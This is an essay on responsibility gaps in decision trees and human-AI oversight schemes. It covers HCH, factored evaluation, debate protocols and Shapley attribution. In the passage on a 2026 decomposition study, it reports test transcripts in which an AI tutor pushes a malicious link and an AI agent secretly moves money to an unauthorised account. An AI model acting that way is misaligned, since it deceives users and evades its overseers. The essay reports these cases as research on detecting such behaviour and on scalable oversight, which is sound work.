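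Deciding in sequence sometimes does not close the responsibility gap at all. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. Suppose that neither does, and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent. If they decided at the same time, neither could have guaranteed clemency, so neither is responsible. In practice, the board decides first. The governor cannot overrule its refusal, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused, so again neither is responsible. Reversing the order does not help.

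Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another sense of responsibility, in which the board is responsible because its refusal guaranteed the execution. But under the prevention-based definition, any process that requires every step to pass has a similar problem with wrongful refusals. If the foundation consulted its panels one after another and the first wrongly rejected a good project, nobody on that panel could have guaranteed the grant, because a later panel might have refused.

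### Checking a large tree

Nine checkers can vote in only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so one can list them all. A hundred can vote in about 10³⁰, which is too many to list, even though the rule for combining their votes may fit on a page. Jiang and Naumov asked how hard it is to detect a gap or diffusion from the rule alone, when each person acts once in a fixed order and sees the earlier moves.

There is no gap exactly when, for every combination of moves that ends badly, there is a person with a move that would have prevented the bad result for every possible later move by the others. This condition has three layers, "for every, there is, for every". Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of this three-layered form. Checking for diffusion has two layers, and they were surprised to find that checking that exactly one person is responsible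 for every bad outcome also has two.

Computer scientists believe that no method can solve such problems quickly in general. They also believe that, unlike with many hard puzzles, there isn't always a short proof that a process has no gap. So a designer can't write arbitrary rules for a thousand nodes and expect a program to confirm that someone will always be responsible. But these limits concern the worst case. We could analyse the foundation's tree by hand because every panel works the same way, and a large tree of identical panels would be no harder.

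### Is this too much to ask?

Naumov and Tao imagine a two-member Senate in which the vice president breaks ties. If both senators vote for a bill on paper ballots, neither could have guaranteed its defeat, so by this definition nobody is responsible for passing it. Yet we would normally say that the two senators decided to pass the bill, so a responsibility gap is not enough to show that nobody decided. The case that nobody decided is stronger for a tree than for the Senate, because none of the checkers voted on the grant.

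One could also object to the principle behind the definition. These researchers cite a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for it, but Frankfurt stated the principle to argue against it. Suppose a checker knows the project is dangerous, hides this and votes yes, and his two colleagues would have voted yes anyway. He couldn't have prevented the grant, but it is hard to believe he bears no responsibility for it.

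Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a less demanding condition before assigning each person a numerical share. A person is responsible if he belongs to some group whose actual choices were enough to guarantee the outcome, and the choices of the rest of that group would not have been enough without his. The conditions compare as follows for the grant, with sealed ballots and a bound top:

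| A checker is responsible if he or she … | Each panel split 2 to 1 | Each panel unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| could have guaranteed a refusal | nobody | nobody |
| would have changed the result by voting the other way | the six who voted yes | nobody |
| was a necessary member of a group whose votes were enough | the six who voted yes | all nine |

Braham and van Hees loosen the definition differently. They ask, according to Jiang and Naumov, whether a person failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. In the split case this again picks out the six who voted yes. But each of the six answered their question honestly. The checker who thought the project worked but was poor value could have done more to prevent the grant only by claiming that it did not work. To do that deliberately, he would also have had to know what the question was for. These looser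 conditions show that some checkers mattered to the result, but mattering to the result by answering honestly is very different from deciding to make the grant.

### Responsibility for the gap

Another reply is that even if nobody is responsible for the outcome, someone may be responsible for that fact. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the organisers assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If they assigned it to nobody, the committee's chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible person, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. If the chair fell ill and nobody replaced her, the next step is to look for someone with third-order responsibility.

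They prove that when n people each act once, in turn and knowing all earlier moves, this search always ends by the nth order, provided the bad outcome was avoidable. Checking gets harder quickly, as each further order adds two layers to the problem.

Suppose the foundation's panels vote in turn and each dissenter votes last, which is the one pattern with a gap. Any of the six who voted yes could have voted no, which would have let the third member of that panel stop the grant and made that member responsible for not stopping it. So all six have second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov recommend their approach partly because it avoids diffusion in one of their examples, but it doesn't do so here.

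With sealed ballots, none of the nine checkers is responsible for the gap, because no checker's vote can ensure that somebody else will be responsible for the grant. Whoever set up the procedure could have ensured this, for example by letting the top decide freely. Designers who bind the top can therefore be responsible for the gap even if they are not responsible for the grant.

The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome together. For the grant, that is any two members of the same panel, which gives nine pairs. Six of those pairs include someone who voted no, and each pair can blame the other eight. Pettit avoids these difficulties by holding the collective agent itself responsible even though none of its members is, but this requires the tree, or the foundation behind it, to be an agent.

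### Who counts as an agent

The term "responsibility gap" also has an older meaning in debates about AI, where it refers to a decision made by something that can't be a morally responsible agent. Trees of models can have both kinds of gap. If the model at the top could have given any answer, it would be a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense. That would close the formal gap, but many people would still deny that the model can bear blame. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

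HCH proper raises the opposite problem, because it may have too few agents for a gap. Suppose nine copies of Hugh fill the panels. If they are nine people, none of them could have guaranteed a refusal. If they are one man acting in nine places, he controlled every vote and could have guaranteed either result, though only if he knew what the questions were for or had resolved beforehand how to answer them. So for HCH, the claim that nobody decides depends on the copies being separate people, which someone who says the answer belongs to Hugh would deny.

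## Experiments in which each person judged only one step

The arguments about ownership mostly take the checkers' answers as given. Researchers have also tested whether answers from people who each see only one step combine into a sound judgement of the whole. The results matter most for the endorsement test. If the combined answers reliably match the verdict a fully informed person would reach, she could accept that verdict as her own even though she took no part in it. If they don't, trees will often return answers that nobody who saw everything would accept, as happened with the grant.

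### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

Ought tested this directly with people in 2020. An expert read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then argued for it even if it was false. The argument consisted of a few subclaims, each with short quotations from the review that seemed to support it. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step, but could use only further quotations.

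Other participants then judged single steps, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged each step, and a formula combined their estimates, accepting a claim only if every step passed. So the two experts saw everything and chose how to divide it into steps, the participants judged the steps, and Ought's formula produced the verdict.

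In this arrangement, no participant asserts the main claim. The people at the top step assert only that it is probably true if the subclaims hold, and the people below each assert one subclaim. As with the specialist panels in the discursive dilemma, the conclusion appears only when someone or something combines these judgments.

Ought tested each claim in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it, and at depth 2, they saw one step of the full argument. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgements.

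| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts of accepted claims at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include two claims that Ought left out of the rest of the analysis.

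Depth 0 was a check that people couldn't guess the answers without evidence, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose between true and false they got 20 of 51 right. The accuracy of 0.55 in the table is little evidence that they could guess, because rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. At depth 2 the participants and the rule together got 34 of 49 right, which is clearly better than guessing. The gain from depth 1 to depth 2 is small, and Ought says that its results don't show whether the two differ significantly. The experiment therefore leaves open whether splitting an argument further makes the verdict better, which is the most important question for anyone who believes in deep trees.

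### One set of judgements, several verdicts

The method would probably do worse on new claims than the table suggests. Several people gave a percentage for each step, and the step passed if a certain percentile of their answers, say the 25th, was above a threshold. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the judgements, separately for each depth, so as to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

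Results differed in other settings. The first two rows below show invented steps with eight judgements each, and the last row gives Ought's actual accuracy at depth 2.

| Judgements of the step (%) | 1st percentile, threshold 29 | 25th percentile, threshold 50 | 50th percentile, threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 45, 60, 76, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 22, fails | 56, passes | 78, passes |
| 35, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 90 | 36, passes | 59, passes | 68, fails |
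| Accuracy on the 49 claims | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

With the settings in the first column, the rule in effect follows the most sceptical participant. Anyone who puts a step below about 29% can defeat the whole claim, whatever the others say. With the settings in the last column, a lone sceptic has almost no influence, but a claim fails if half the people judging any one step are only mildly convinced. The participants' judgments are the same in every column, so whoever picks the percentile has a good deal of control over which claims stand. This supports the view that the answer is the designers' decision.

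The settings mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the step to support a false claim. The low estimates were the useful ones. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step and looked at the weakest step of each argument, that step fell below 25% in nine of the arguments for false claims and in only one of the arguments for true ones.

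### The rich kids who were not at school

Ought examined why errors occurred with the middle settings (the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50). It counted nine false claims that passed, although the accuracy of 0.59 would imply eight, and twelve true claims that failed.

One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other saying that the film becomes one about "slumming brats". A participant who sees only these words will naturally picture teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, as the whole review makes clear, for instance by mentioning that one of the group is a college graduate. The second expert knew this, but the clues were spread across a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no quotation of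 about 200 characters combined them.

Ought describes the pattern with conditional probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The participants who accepted the step were asked how likely the claim was given the quotations, and "fairly likely" was a sensible reply. That reply is wrong only if it is taken as a verdict on the review, which no participant gave.

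Another false claim passed even though the people who judged the top step could have seen the gap in its support. The claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Nothing in the subclaims shows that the political statement was what pleased him, and in fact he cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. A more careful judge could have stopped this claim, whereas more care would not have helped with the high-school activists.

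Ought suggests dividing complicated steps further and letting the second expert explain an objection in her own words. Dividing steps further fits the case of the film banned in China, but it could make the other kind of mistake worse, since smaller pieces leave each person with less context. An explanation such as "these characters are in their twenties" would fix the other case, but the participants would have to take the expert's word for it or see further evidence. If they take her word, the step rests on the judgement of someone who read the whole review, and the experiment then partly tests whether people trust her.

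Some true claims failed because the evidence for them couldn't be quoted in parts. In one review, the writer shows that they like the film by listing the indignities its heroine puts up with: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belching smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. A reader can't learn much about the film's quality from any single sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is warm. The reader gets an overall impression, much as Wei Dai's translator uses knowledge that she can't divide among copies of herself. However, Ought attributes eight of the twelve failures largely to mistakes the experts made when they wrote the claims and arguments.

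Evans (2020) announced the results on an alignment forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai later commented that the results did "not seem very conclusive" and that he could find no further reports, although Ought had talked of doing more experiments. The experiments used only 49 short arguments with at most two levels, so they can't settle how a deep tree would behave, but they do show that a group can follow its instructions sensibly and still return a verdict that any reader of the full text would reject.

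### Summaries by people who hadn't read the book

A year later, researchers at OpenAI divided up the work of producing something, whereas Ought had divided up the work of checking. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3, then the company's language model, to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into passages short enough for the model to take in at once. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book.

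The model combined the summaries at every level. Human labellers trained it on one passage or one group of summaries at a time, either by writing an example summary or by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They didn't need to have read the book, so the researchers could train on long texts without paying people to read them.

For the final test, people who had read the whole book rated the finished summaries from 1 to 7. They gave roughly 5% of the model's summaries a six, about the average for summaries written by people, and roughly 15% a five. The rest scored lower. A labeller who sees one passage can tell whether a summary is faithful to it, but not whether a letter that a character hides there will matter 300 pages later. The labellers' approval of each part was therefore a limited guide to what a reader would think of the whole.

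Models can now take in far longer texts, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current system would summarise a novel. The arrangement still matters because judging the parts and judging the whole were separate jobs, and the researchers could compare the results.

### Ten questions about gardening

In more recent experiments, a model splits the question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke each question into sub-questions, answered them, and stated its confidence in each answer. Wherever its confidence was below 0.8, a person also had to answer the sub-question. GPT-5-mini then read all the sub-answers, its own and the person's, and wrote the final answer.

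Unlike Ought's participants, these people saw the whole question beside the list of sub-questions. According to the description of the interface, they also saw the model's proposed sub-answers, but Xu and colleagues say elsewhere that the participants did not. The final data come from 59 non-specialists and from questions on which the model was least confident. Xu and colleagues report percentages for a test set of 122 such questions, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages. The "people alone" were a different, larger group who answered the same questions without help, and their answer to each question is a majority vote.

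| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Split by the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Factual search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The gains over people alone were 25 percentage points on reading passages and 10 on factual search, which amount to only four questions and two questions. Over the whole set, splitting did worse than either people alone or the model alone. With so few questions, most of these differences could be chance. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of individual people who worked with sub-questions and those who worked without help.

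All 17 answers on the deception task were wrong, which is hard to put down to chance. Xu and colleagues' introduction gives the change as zero points, but zero was the score. People had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten sub-questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced fourteen sub-questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them itself with high confidence. None of the sub-questions was about whether the assistant was suspicious, so nobody had to answer that.

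A person who read the gardening conversation could well have noticed the link, but she could have mentioned it only in an optional comment on one of the sub-answers, and the model would then have determined how to use the comment. So even someone who sees everything needs a place in the procedure where what she has seen can change the answer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that splitting a question helps when it has independent parts and hurts when someone has to weigh everything together. Splitting works well for factual search. For example, to identify a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, people can look up each date separately. The graduate-level science questions required applying several expert constraints at once. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every sub-question with a confidence of 0.90 or more, asked no one for help and still got the final answer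 wrong. In some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into symbols with complete confidence but never listed solving the puzzle as a step.

On the reading passages, GPT-5-mini sent only 0.5% of its sub-questions to people, and the result tied with the model working alone. The combination did better than unaided people on those sixteen questions, but by the source test the answers were GPT-5-mini's. Someone who looked only at the gain over unaided people might credit it to collaboration, even though the people did almost nothing.

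### Telling people what the sub-questions are for

In October 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Shi, Christ and colleagues interpret the earlier deception result as a case in which the task's purpose was lost when it was split. They say it remains open which tasks people can usefully divide and how to preserve their purpose when they do.

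The revised method tries to keep the overall objective in view. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, first states that objective, explains how each sub-question bears on it, and may split unresolved sub-questions again. Where it is confident, it suggests answers that the person can edit. It then writes a final response, which the person reviews. This puts the person in something like the position of a free top, whereas in the earlier experiment GPT-5-mini decided the final answer.

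Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions from eight datasets, taking the most common answer among three people for each question. The complete failure on deception did not recur. On transcripts of agents with a secret harmful task, which came from one of the sources the earlier team had used, groups given sub-questions were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% for unassisted groups. Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. Across all the questions, people's accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with sub-questions.

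Despite that small rise, on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, people working with sub-questions were right only 21.8% of the time, against 36.2% for people without help. On the questions that Gemini got right, their accuracy was 11.5 points higher. The assisted people agreed with the model more often, whether or not it was correct. On one dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, and in 86.5% of the sessions it left no sub-question blank for the person to answer. Shi and colleagues warn that they can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so something other than the method may explain part of the difference.

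One of their examples shows how a series of steps that each look correct can lead people away from a better answer. A user asked a chatbot whether studies had found any bad effects of music on hormones, then chose between two replies. Both made the same four points. Reply A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in "the movie you watched", while reply B had a generic introduction and ending. The user preferred A, and so did all three people who compared the replies without help.

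Gemini split the comparison into sub-questions and answered them in advance. It answered that the user's message did not mention a movie, that reply A ended with an invented or irrelevant reference, and that reply B was better overall. All three people who saw these answers chose B. But the researchers had shown everyone only the last message of the conversation, and the movie may well have come up earlier. If it had, the first sub-answer was true of the message on the screen, and the second was a reasonable inference from it but wrong. The unassisted people had no more context, and each was only 50% confident. They may have just liked reply A's friendlier ending. Still, their vague impression agreed with the user's own choice, while the explicit steps led the assisted people to B with an argument that sounded better.

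### Specialists who can only say no

In all these experiments, someone tries to get the right answer to each question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give experts the easier task of ruling out wrong answers to problems that cross too many fields for any one expert to solve. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient, for example, may still be sure that the patient has no heart disease. Yin and colleagues show that researchers can use enough of these judgements to measure how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct answer to most of the questions.

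Each question has K possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each one. For every question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in his or her field. If the specialist says yes, the organisers have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they know one wrong answer and check whether the AI system avoided it.

A system that gives the correct answer always avoids it. A system that gives a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the specialist has ruled out one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random. If the system's accuracy is A, the share q of ruled-out answers that it avoids is therefore, on average,

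q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

and rearranging gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

The method needs more judgements because a "no" carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of 100 known answers when the accuracy is 70% and there are four options, the organisers would need about 386 rejections. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q also becomes an error of three points in A, so the specialists have to be reliable when they say no. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing question sets, including some from finance and medicine, and also used the estimate as a training signal to improve AI agents.

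In this scheme the local judgements together support a firm conclusion only about the system as a whole. After a thousand cases, the organisers may know that the system gets about 70% of its diagnoses right, but not whether it got a particular patient's right. The cardiologist can fully stand behind her "no", because it remains a judgement about her own field whatever she didn't see. But if the hospital then follows the system's diagnosis, the specialists have not made or approved that diagnosis. They have only given the hospital a reason to trust the system.

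### A false step that nobody can find

Ought's second expert knew why the claim about the activists was false, but had no short quotation that proved it. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano wrote after running debates between people, describes a worse case, in which even the expert doesn't know which step is wrong. In these debates, as in Christiano's game about the photograph of a cat, the opponent names the step he disputes, and the two debaters narrow their disagreement until a judge can check it. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, provided that an honest opponent can always point to the false step.

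Judging only one step fails when the argument is obfuscated. For example, a 100-step calculation that a dam is safe might contain an error in one step, though every step looks fine and even the person who wrote the calculation may not know where the error is. An honest engineer has good reason to doubt the conclusion, because similar dams have failed. But when he has to name the false step, he can only guess, with about a one in a hundred chance of being right. The judge examines the step he names, finds nothing wrong with it and rules that the dam is safe.

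A rule that accepts an argument when every step passes would accept this one too. Suppose a careful reader gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are correct is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the conclusion is more likely to be unsupported than supported, even though no step looks doubtful. More votes on each step would not help. They worked for the million-move puzzle because the mistakes were random slips, whereas everybody who looks at the dam calculation overlooks the same error. Nor can the judge simply distrust long arguments, since many true conclusions need them and a sound calculation would look the same.

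In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) offer an answer that changes what the opponent has to do. One AI system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't need to say which one is false. The prover can then object that one of the probabilities is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim in the same way.

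In the dam example, the estimator gives each of the 100 steps 99%, which implies that the conclusion has little support. A prover who doesn't know where the error is can't reliably show that any one of these numbers is wrong, so the estimator no longer loses for failing to find an error that the prover couldn't find either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

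The most important assumption, stability, is that an honest prover has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold fails this condition even if every step is true. If the estimator puts each step at 99% instead of 100%, confidence in the conclusion drops to 37%, and the prover would have to win an argument over a single percentage point. An argument from three independent lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough to show that the dam is safe, is more stable. If each has a 90% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 99.9% chance, and lowering each to 89% barely changes it. The protocol therefore suits claims with several supports better than claims that rest on one long calculation, and some true claims may have only a long calculation to support them.

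This theorem is about idealised debaters and doesn't show how people and current models would fare, but it does change the human judge's role. The prover chooses how to split the claim, the estimator's probabilities determine how the pieces combine, and the judge checks only the small claim at the end of the chain. Her ruling can decide the debate, so she has some control over the outcome. But if she rules that a pressure reading on the last page was correct, the conclusion that the dam is safe still comes almost entirely from the two systems.

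## What the person at the top of the tree controls

If the person at the top is free to return any answer, whatever the nodes below report, she formally decides what the tree answers. But she sees only the question, the answers to the sub-questions she asked, and whatever she can look up in her fifteen minutes. On a question about supersymmetry, she therefore chooses an answer with almost no understanding of it.

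### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The paper is about firms, but its model fits a free top closely.

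In the model, a principal and her subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first. With probability E the principal finds out what every project is worth, and with probability e the subordinate does. A principal who has found out picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate has found out, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. His favourite is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Leaving out the cost of effort, she can expect

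E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The person at the top really decides only the questions she can judge for herself. When she relies on an answer from the nodes below her, they have real authority, although she could have overruled them. Suppose she can judge one question in 20 for herself, and the nodes below her find an answer nine times in ten. She then decides 5% of questions on her own knowledge and passes on the nodes' answer to 85.5%. The remaining 9.5% get no informed answer.

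In HCH proper, the copies share the values of the person at the top, so α is close to 1. She loses almost nothing by rubber-stamping their answers and has good reason to trust them. But α only measures how well the answer suits her, while E measures how often she is the one who picks it. A high α therefore supports her claim to the decision under the endorsement test but not under the control test.

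Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that push real authority downwards. An overloaded principal has no time to learn about each project, so she approves many that she would otherwise have rejected. Urgency has the same effect. They mention external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it. A person at the top of the tree who first hears of supersymmetry when the sub-answers arrive is in a similar position.

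### What a free top can do

The person at the top can choose the sub-questions, and her choice can determine the result. In iterated amplification, she asks them one at a time and reads each answer before choosing the next. All nine of the foundation's checkers oppose the grant, so she would get a unanimous no if she asked any panel "Should we fund this?", but three yeses if she asked separately about effectiveness, value and harm.

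The person at the top can also choose how to word her questions. If she asks "Does the project do harm?", the panel has to decide whether two years of building noise counts as harm, which it wouldn't have to do if she asked "Could the project injure anyone?" Low-bandwidth oversight removes most of this freedom, because she can send only messages from a set the designers fixed.

Being able to ask again gives her considerable power over the result. Suppose she can run the panels up to three times, with a new seating plan each time. About 52% of seating plans lead to approval. If she stops at the first approval, the foundation makes the grant about 89% of the time. If she stops at the first refusal, it refuses about 86% of the time. The nine opinions stay the same, and she can push the result either way without knowing anything about the project.

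The person at the top also combines the sub-answers. Christiano and colleagues place the goal of the whole system in this step. Their model gets no definition of a good answer other than the one implicit in how the human combines the sub-answers.

Finally, she can answer against what she has heard, but she seldom has good reason to. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the tree is right 90% of the time, her own hunch is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the odds that the tree is right are

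0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1.

When the tree is more accurate than the person at the top, she should go with its answer. A sensible person who is free to override the tree will therefore return the same answer as one who is bound to accept it. Her freedom matters only when she has a particular reason to trust herself, such as a sub-answer from her own field or two sub-answers that contradict each other.

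### Whether choosing the questions is deciding

The person at the top arguably decides the answer by choosing the questions, even if she can't assess any of the replies. Whoever sets a committee's agenda has a lot of influence over its conclusions, and the grant depends entirely on whether anyone asks the whole question. Choosing the three conditions would also give her a claim to the decision under the source test.

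One objection to treating the answer as the decision of the person at the top is that she chose the questions without knowing what difference they would make. If she knows no physics, she doesn't know which questions about supersymmetry are worth asking, so she has to ask the tree for those as well. Christiano and colleagues suggest that once the model is very sophisticated, the human might delegate even the task of finding a useful sub-question. If she gets her questions from the tree, sends them back down and approves what returns, she is only relaying an answer.

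Each argument seems right about a different kind of top. Suppose one top knows that every panel will split 2 to 1, and asks the three separate questions because she wants a yes. She has decided to make the grant and used the panels to do it. Another asks the same three questions because they are the obvious ones. She helped cause the grant, but it is hard to say she decided on it unless she also made up her own mind when the answers came in. The messages in the two trees would be identical, so nobody could tell from the log which top was which.

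The objection that the person at the top only relays the tree's answers is stronger for facts than for values. Even if she can't check the cost estimates for a transit system, she can decide whether a cheaper network justifies a longer walk to the station. But she can do this only if the answers she receives describe the trade-off. If a node reports "the cheaper network is better", that answer already includes a judgment about how much extra walking the savings are worth, and she may not notice that there was anything to weigh. Her share of the decision therefore depends on what the answers contain as well as on what the rules let her do with them.

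### Three measures of influence

Causation theorists and game theorists have ways to measure how much each participant mattered to a result. Their work is about votes, accidents and software, so applying it to a tree extends it, but the grant case is small enough to work out by hand.

A person is a but-for cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without what he did. This is the same as the control test, so with a bound top, the six yes-voters are but-for causes when the panels split, and nobody is when the panels are unanimous.

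The unanimous result seems too harsh, since somebody's votes produced the grant. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with it by asking how far each person was from mattering. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on him, his degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k),

or 0 if he is not a cause at all. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In one won 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6. On a unanimous panel of three, one colleague would have to switch, so each checker's degree is 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

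Degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1. With split panels, six people each have a degree of 1. Shapley credit, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, shares out a fixed total instead. Imagine the players joining one after another in a random order. Each player's credit is his average contribution at the moment he joins, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

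where n is the number of players and v(S) is what the group S achieves without the rest. Mu and Najib use this formula for responsibility, with v(S) as the probability of the bad outcome when the members of S do what they actually did and everyone else tries to prevent it.

If everyone outside the group tries to stop the grant, the group can secure it only if it contains all six yes-voters. The last of the six to join gets the credit, and each is last in a sixth of the possible orders, so each gets 1/6. The three dissenters get nothing. If the person at the top is free to decide, and she agrees to the grant but would have refused if any panel had said no, then her agreement is also necessary, so she and the six yes-voters get 1/7 each.

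| | Split 2 to 1, bound top | Split 2 to 1, free top | Unanimous, bound top | Unanimous, free top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, each yes-voter | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, top | none | 1 | none | 1 |
| Shapley credit, each yes-voter | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/9 | about 0.08 |
| Shapley credit, top | none | 1/7 | none | about 0.31 |

In the second column, both measures give the free person at the top the same credit as a checker. Yet only she could have guaranteed a refusal, which made her responsible under Naumov and Tao's strategic definition. The measures depend on the votes actually cast, and with split panels every yes vote was necessary. When the panels are unanimous, the checkers can replace one another but no one can replace her, so her credit rises to about four times that of any one checker.

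Her credit also depends on what she would have done in other circumstances. If she had already decided to fund the project whatever the panels reported, she would get all the credit and the checkers none, even with the same three reports and the same signature. A log of the run would not show whether she had decided in advance.

These numbers don't measure what people knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what he knew before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the person at the top of the tree signs an answer about supersymmetry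 that she believes is 95% likely to be right, and it is wrong, her degree of blame is 0.05, although her signature was decisive. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more than what he did know, particularly in legal arguments. They also say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral responsibility seems to require.

### A rule that flags and a model that explains

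Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, used all three measures to audit a working system of AI agents that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence and another retrieves regulations. A language model, the "judge", then gives a verdict with a written justification that cites the regulations, and a gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it. A fixed rule also flags any transaction linked to a wallet that another model has scored at 0.90 or higher, whatever the judge concluded.

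The audit works by replacing a component's output and running the pipeline again. The researchers first chose a stand-in for each component. Without the judge there is no verdict, without the gate the judge's flags pass through, and without the rule nothing overrides the verdict. They froze the evidence for each of 120 cases, ran every combination of real components and stand-ins, and worked out the Shapley credit for the probability of a flag. On average the pipeline flagged a case with probability 0.587:

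| | Credit for flags | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wallet rule | +0.554 | 94% |
| Judge | +0.119 | 20% |
| Gate | −0.087 | −15% |

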